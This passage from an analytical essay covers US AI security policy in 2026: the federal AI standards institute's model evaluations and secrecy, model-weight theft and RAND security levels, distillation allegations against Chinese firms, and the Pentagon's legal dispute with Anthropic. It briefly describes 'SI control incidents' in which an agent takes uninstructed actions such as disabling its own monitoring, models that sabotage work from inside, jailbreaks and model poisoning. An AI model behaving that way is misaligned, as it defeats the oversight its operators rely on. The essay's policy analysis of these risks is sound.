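The test of political narratives measured agreement with one government's falsehoods, so it could hardly have revealed any slant in the American models. It also shows that the institute was still examining what models say about politics. British ministers had excluded bias and freedom of speech from their institute's work, but the US government still treated both as relevant to national security when assessing Chinese models.

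In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it published the results on 1 May. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model to date and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The testers used nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of the nine were "held out", meaning that the developers could not have trained on the questions, and CAISI had built one of those itself. On eight of the benchmarks, DeepSeek compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as follows:

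| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 6 |
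| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

How far DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 depends heavily on which tests one trusts. DeepSeek came within seven points on five of the eight, and the other three account for almost the whole difference. Two of those three are the held-out tests, which suggests that DeepSeek's scores on published tests overstate its ability, perhaps because its training data included similar questions. The older tests may also be too easy to separate good models, since no model can score above 100 percent.

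Held-out tests are generally the better guide for this reason, but outsiders cannot repeat a test whose questions they cannot see, so they must trust an institute whose sixth task is to secure American dominance of AI standards. The results don't look like propaganda, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro equalled or beat OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences and mathematics, and a government body intent on belittling the DeepSeek model could have left that comparison out.

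### The halt to publication

The institute's public reports on models soon stopped, or nearly stopped. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for classified testing of models' cyber capabilities. A week later, on 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the institute. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. The *Journal* connected the instruction to growing concern about national security. The concern has some basis, because a detailed account of which model breaks into networks most reliably would interest criminals as well as defenders.

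Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. He also said its work on DeepSeek's weaknesses had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let the institute continue alongside the NSA and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

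Budd did not dispute that advanced AI was a security matter. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned of stolen technology and attacks by foreign states, but did not mention misaligned models. He and the White House started from the same threat but drew opposite conclusions about secrecy. This complicates the view that security language by itself closes down debate, though Budd could object only because somebody had told a newspaper about the order.

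The halt also fits the Paris School's account better than the Copenhagen School's. Officials changed who could read a set of test results, and the public learned of it from a leak. Nobody gave a speech about an emergency or asked Congress for new powers.

The extent of the halt is less clear. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, because NIST has since posted new guidance from the institute and news of a joint exercise with its British counterpart. The institute's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report. The administration may have meant to keep only results about American models secret, or it may have relaxed the order, but this one assessment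 does not show which.

### A third name and an old mandate

The third name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". At a lunch with technology executives on 29 September 2026, he said the government would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes him explaining that it was "superior intelligence". Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reported that the change applied across the federal government, although some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate. By 12 October, a news report had used the institute's new name, "CAISSI", in which the letters A and I now stand for "Advancing Innovation".

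This renaming is therefore weak evidence of how the government views risk, but it makes American documents harder to interpret. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, for the systems that others call AI, so a warning about SI could concern either an existing chatbot or the superhuman machine that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build first.

The mandate hardly changed. In November 2026 the institute's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The three examples of demonstrable risks were the same, and neither misalignment nor loss of control appeared.

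In October the institute joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, in publishing voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach either the limits its operator set on the task or the controls that keep people in charge. The agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker caused it by tricking the agent with a planted message or building a backdoor into the model, so such an action is not a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target.

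This defines misaligned behaviour without using the term. It settles one of the hard cases about safety and security by separating a deceptive model that slips its controls from a hijacked one. The definition may not cover gradual loss of control, because a person would have asked for each action.

The NSA (2026) described the same guidance more narrowly, as covering agents' actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance itself also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The difference could matter, because an incident in which an agent disables its monitoring inside a laboratory may harm nobody outside and still be the clearest warning a developer gets.

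Two other publications from that autumn show that NIST now addresses misuse and misbehaviour together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people about attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about uplift, which is the extra ability a person gains by using a model and is mainly used to measure misuse.

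As in Britain, concern about models that act against their operators continued as a security issue. But the American institute took up this work without any change to its instructions, so a future commerce secretary could drop it and the institute would still be carrying out the six tasks Lutnick set.

### Closer to the White House

The institute has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute* gives the same figure for its first budget, in March 2024. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

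Around the time of the first dismissal, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior institute officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department and the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI. That month Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. In November two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

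Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to do such evaluations. Supporters of the move think being near the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. The institute already had limited independence, because it answered to a cabinet secretary who had told it to promote American dominance. Still, Kratsios and Cairncross help set AI and cyber policy, and they would now be the first to receive test results that contradicted it. Since the institute no longer regularly publishes its evaluations, outsiders would have trouble noticing if a finding were suppressed.

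Some recent evidence supports Carson's view that the institute's core mission survived. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the institute test models before and after release. The institute had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives. Access to unreleased models was the main thing Biden's memorandum had asked it to seek, and it now had that access from more companies than in 2024. But Carson also said in 2025 that lawmakers must give the institute enough resources and authority. Its budget has not grown, and its agreements remain voluntary. By August 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

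## AI companies on stolen weights and copied models

AI companies warn that a rival could take what they have built by stealing a model's weights, or by asking the model millions of questions and training another model on its answers. The companies often present both as Chinese threats to American security, but the two require different defences, and the public evidence for them differs.

### What a thief gains

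A frontier model is expensive to train and cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing about 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. Someone who stole the weights would also need to know the model's architecture, or basic design, but more people already know that, and the thief might work it out from the weights.

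Once a thief runs a stolen model elsewhere, the developer can't see what people ask it, ban users or switch it off, and the thief can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. This makes weight theft a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Even a decision to pause development would affect only the copies that the developer still controls.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 routes to a model's weights. Some exploit common weaknesses, such as weak passwords and out-of-date software. Others involve bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired or breaking in with weapons. Attackers had already used most of these routes against real organizations. Defending well against one route does not make up for defending poorly against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone bribes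 an engineer.

RAND then proposed five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Individual criminals, or skilled groups making little effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees |
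| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their routine operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations |

SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, a company would keep its weights, except for the copies serving customers, on a network with no outside connection. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security agencies.

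The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore more useful as shared terms for discussing security than as a guarantee of protection.

Research ideas, which also worried Aschenbrenner, are harder to protect than weights because they can leak in a conversation or a conference talk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to these ideas. At the higher levels, companies would have to divide researchers into compartments and restrict their travel and communication, which would make an AI company feel much more like a weapons laboratory.

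### Security promises and their limits

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting unreleased models, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 by 2026. This would leave them exposed to a determined state, and the essay lists lapses that took much less skill to exploit. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model through a misconfigured website system, and later that month it accidentally published source code for its programming tool. In April an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The essay does not report that anyone copied a model's weights in these incidents.

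Most large developers have published safety policies that specify when they will tighten security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation group METR, compares 12 of these policies and finds that protecting model weights is a common component. Developers usually set a *capability threshold*, a point at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and require stronger protections for models that reach it.

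Anthropic applied this method on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, part of a company scale separate from RAND's. The relevant threshold was a model's ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold but could not rule it out. It added filters against misuse and more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that employees get a second person's approval to access the weights.

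Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the computers that hold its models' weights. A frontier model's weights take up a lot of storage, so such a limit makes them slow to steal. If a model filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying it would take nearly 12 days, during which somebody might notice. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary.

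ASL-3 covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. According to its record of changes, Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. This left the people best placed to steal the weights outside the standard's scope, whereas RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

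Anthropic left out states because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That is sensible if the danger is a biological weapon, since a major power already has biologists. It fits less well with the company's public warnings about China, which concern a rival state acquiring advanced AI at all.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy went further. Its next standard, ASL-4, would have protected weights from theft by states, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of company safeguards. The review expressed doubt that Anthropic was on track to meet this standard, but noted that no other company had even said it wanted to provide such protection. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than the SL4 security level.

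Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, and turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not weaken any protection already in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic responded to this structural risk by making fewer commitments that apply only to itself.

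The current policy recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It also recommends controls on a company's staff, including the chief executive, and monitoring for models that might sabotage the work from inside. The policy therefore treats misalignment and the abuse of power within the company as security threats, which seldom come up in the public argument about China.

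In October 2026, Anthropic was aiming to complete most of a broad list of security improvements by July 2027, although it thought its models might be able to automate research as soon as early 2027, months before that deadline. It had built a prototype of an isolated research environment, but in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises extra safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this an exception, because most companies' policies attach the strongest protections to released models. But OpenAI gives few details of the extra security, and some unreleased models might never undergo the tests that would classify them as Critical.

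Gekker and colleagues want public money for security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. The economic argument for this is fairly strong. A company whose weights are stolen loses revenue, but if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on others. Without intervention, the company will therefore probably spend less on security than the public would want.

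### What the companies told Washington about China

OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidized and state-controlled in a submission to the White House science office on 13 March 2025, when the office was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. OpenAI compared the risk of building on DeepSeek's models to the risk of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and warned that America's lead in AI was narrow and shrinking.

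Several of OpenAI's requests would have helped the company whatever China did. It wanted federal rules to override the growing number of state AI laws and the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted work. Neither change would make a model's weights harder to steal. OpenAI argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. In securitization theory's terms, OpenAI was the securitizing actor, American leadership was the referent object and the White House was the audience.

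Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mostly argued for limits on selling advanced chips to China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) answered claims that DeepSeek's cheap, capable models had shown such controls to be useless. It argued that costs were falling everywhere and that DeepSeek's results roughly fit that trend. Amodei also denied that export controls were a way to avoid competition.

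In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that withholding chips would give democracies extra time, some of which they could use to build AI more carefully. The essay also treats misaligned AI as a major danger and includes AI companies among those who might abuse the technology to gain power. Its argument is broader than OpenAI's submission and closer to Aschenbrenner's plan. Like that plan, it depends on someone using the lead to work on safety, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause a month after the essay appeared.

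### Distillation

On 23 February 2026, the day before it published its new policy, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models by *distillation*. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer of the student sends the teacher a large number of prompts, collects the answers and adjusts the student until it tends to answer in the same way. If x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer and p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives that answer, training tries to

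minimize over the student's weights: the average of −log p(y | x)

In distillation, the student's developer never obtains the teacher's weights and still needs its own model, chips and engineers. The student imitates the teacher in the areas that the prompts covered, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the whole model. Limiting the flow of data out of a data centre does little against distillation, because the teacher's answers leave through the ordinary service that customers pay for.

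RAND blurs this distinction somewhat by including distillation among its 38 routes. Distillation belongs in a survey of threats because a rival can use it to reproduce some of what makes the weights valuable, but a count of distillation attempts is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

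| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three and the one OpenAI had compared to Huawei, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would be useful training data. Others asked Claude to grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training.

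Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It alleges that the companies evaded this restriction through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make ordinary use unlikely, but Anthropic only described its evidence and did not publish the records.

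Technology news site TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded publicly. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text. That denial concerned OpenAI's models and an earlier DeepSeek model, so it does not address Anthropic's account. Anthropic repeated its accusations in a threat report on 10 September 2026, which named Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

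Distillation is also normal practice, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's announcement mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. It is also somewhat awkward for the industry to defend its right to learn from other people's writing while objecting when rivals learn from its models. The fraudulent accounts are a real difference, but they only make the method of access wrong and don't settle whether learning from a model's answers is wrong in itself.

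Anthropic argues that copied models threaten national security because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Dangerous abilities could then reach armies, spies and, if the developer publishes the weights, anyone. This is plausible, and the US institute did find DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak. But a Chinese model trained without copying Claude could be just as poorly protected.

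Anthropic also argues that Chinese progress does not show that export controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It adds that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. A year earlier, Amodei had defended the same controls while accepting DeepSeek's account of its training. The case for controls may be sound on either account, but it is suspicious if weak Chinese models count as evidence that the controls work and strong ones count as evidence of copying, because then no result could count against it. To avoid this problem, Anthropic would have to show how much the copying improved the models, which a count of exchanges does not measure.

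### A real threat or a commercial argument?

One view is that the companies are right that capable states want frontier AI, and that no safety policy can work if those states can steal it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* makes a version of this argument that does not depend on China, which is that criminals might steal a model and publish it, letting anyone use it. The review accepts that only SL5 would assure safety, but advises even a careful company against adopting it alone, partly because less careful rivals would still be rushing.

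A more suspicious reading is that talk of security protects the leading companies' position. If the government treats Chinese models as dangerous, American customers have fewer cheap alternatives. If it treats published weights as a security problem, the developers who give their models away, including American ones, suffer most. And as long as China seems about to catch up, the leading companies have a reason not to slow down. Leicht made a related point about forecasts of a government takeover, which some of the forecasters stood to gain from.

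Documented thefts give the first reading only limited support. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the other model. Neither was a foreign intelligence operation. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The case confirms that insiders are a real threat, but the files he copied were not model weights.

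No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because national-security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Without public cases, outsiders must largely trust companies and intelligence agencies about the scale of the danger, which is the situation the Paris School warns about.

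The value of stolen weights depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, the US institute estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Its developer, Moonshot, is one of the companies accused of copying. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cybersecurity. These estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap shrank from eight months to three.

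If the gap is three to eight months, someone who stole a model already on sale would gain about that much time over someone who waited to download an open one. Those months could still matter, for instance while hospitals and banks repair weaknesses that a new model can find. Anthropic's testers found that open models trailed the frontier on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks but often still had worrying abilities. Weight security therefore delays misuse more than it prevents it, unless governments also restrict open models. Such restrictions would address the threat and also serve the companies' commercial interest. Stealing an unreleased model would be worth more, because it may be well ahead of anything on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends protecting unreleased models first.

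A small gap between American and Chinese models does not show how much copying helped, since it could reflect distillation, good engineering or both. Comparing two similar models, one trained with a teacher model's answers and one without, could help measure the effect. A neutral body could also inspect Anthropic's records and the Chinese companies' training data. The alleged scale of the copying is fairly well supported, but its contribution to Chinese progress is unknown without such checks.

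Companies' motives are easier to judge from what they ask for and what they give up. Requests for protection against theft address the threat, but requests for relief from state laws do not. Anthropic has accepted some costs by forgoing sales in China and having staff work on security (5.2 percent of its workforce in May 2025). However, it withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause.

Both readings can be true, because a company can profit from describing a real danger. Anthropic has promised that by 15 January 2027 it will publish either proposals for governments to act on the speed of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against them. A company that used China only as an excuse to race would have little reason to raise the subject, though much will depend on whether the proposals would slow Anthropic before Chinese developers agreed to slow down too.

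## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. The department acted after Anthropic refused to let it use the Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Congress had created the "supply chain risk" category to keep spies and saboteurs out of military computer systems. Anthropic, an American company, had urged Washington to treat AI as a contest with China. It sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

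### From negotiation to ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

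In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Biden had used the Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their models. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that buying from Anthropic is dangerous,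 while the second implies that the Pentagon needs its product.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

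He made the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also the department's negotiator. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What each side argued

The department's central argument was that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that within those limits the elected president and his appointees decide how to fight. It argued that a supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision without having been elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception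 to one of its limits.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, put the case more mildly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it, but he objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

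Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Its argument about surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

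The argument about weapons is like a manufacturer's warning that a product is unfit for some purpose. The argument about surveillance goes further, because it relies on a company's contract to fill a gap that Congress has left in the law. The department could fairly question Amodei's authority to fill it. But a promise to use AI only lawfully protects nobody where the law sets no limits. Anthropic was also refusing only on its own behalf, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

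The department therefore needed another argument to show that Anthropic was dangerous as well as difficult. In his four-page memorandum, Michael argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the department with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when it began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

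The evidence for sabotage was poor. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government's lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. They also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Both sides started from the fact that nobody can fully predict what such a model will do. Anthropic concluded that Claude should not make some decisions, while the department concluded that it had to be able to trust the firm that trained the model. Framing the dispute as a security matter shifted attention from the model's behaviour to the supplier's attitude. But a misaligned model could act against its operators however loyal its developer was, so a more agreeable supplier would not remove that danger.

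### How other companies responded

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised such concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the department with AI. In a memo to staff that day, which later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

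That description comes from an angry competitor and is weak evidence of what OpenAI's contract permits. Hegseth's January order is better evidence of what the department wanted from everyone. Under an "any lawful use" clause with no further limits, only the law would restrict the military's use of a model for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Trade associations for government contractors reported cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that their members could be next.

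### Two laws and two courts

The department designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
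| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the designation and the orders of 27 February | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

The 2010 law covers the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national-security system, add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Lin took this to mean covert acts, not open arguments about contract terms. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

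The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

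In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a risk covered by the 2018 act. The two judges' questions at the May hearing had suggested this outcome. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

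Unpredictability is a reason for caution about every frontier model, including those of the suppliers that accepted the department's terms. CCIA, an industry association, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

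On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

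At the start of December, the practical situation was much as MeriTalk had described it in April. Anthropic could not supply the Pentagon, and contractors could not use Claude in their work for it. Other federal agencies could still use Claude, as could contractors in their other work.

### Was it an extraordinary measure?

In the strict sense, a securitizing actor uses a threat to justify breaking rules that would otherwise apply. Trump and Hegseth made a securitizing move on 27 February when they said that Anthropic endangered American troops and national security. Some of the measures that followed departed further from normal politics than others.

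A decision to stop buying Claude would have been ordinary procurement, and neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed that. The supply-chain risk designation is harder to classify, because the department was using powers Congress had given it. But Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes the statute at issue in the Washington case as rarely used, and NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government had never applied the label to an American company before.

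The 2010 law also leaves out the usual procedures for barring a contractor. Lin presumed that Congress omitted them because most of the adversaries it had in mind were foreign and had no right to due process. Under Dück and Lucke's test, a step is extraordinary if it would not have been possible without the threat. The designation meets that test because the law permits one only where it is necessary to protect national security. This holds even if the D.C. Circuit was right that the department acted lawfully.

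The dispute also illustrates what they call institutionalisation. Congress passed the 2010 measure because it feared attacks through a globalized technology industry. Sixteen years later, the department could still use that power against a San Francisco company that disagreed with it over limits on use.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic fits the strict definition best. The government conceded that no statute authorized it and did not defend it in court. The announcements still had effects before any judge could intervene. Defence contractors began assessing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they remained in force.

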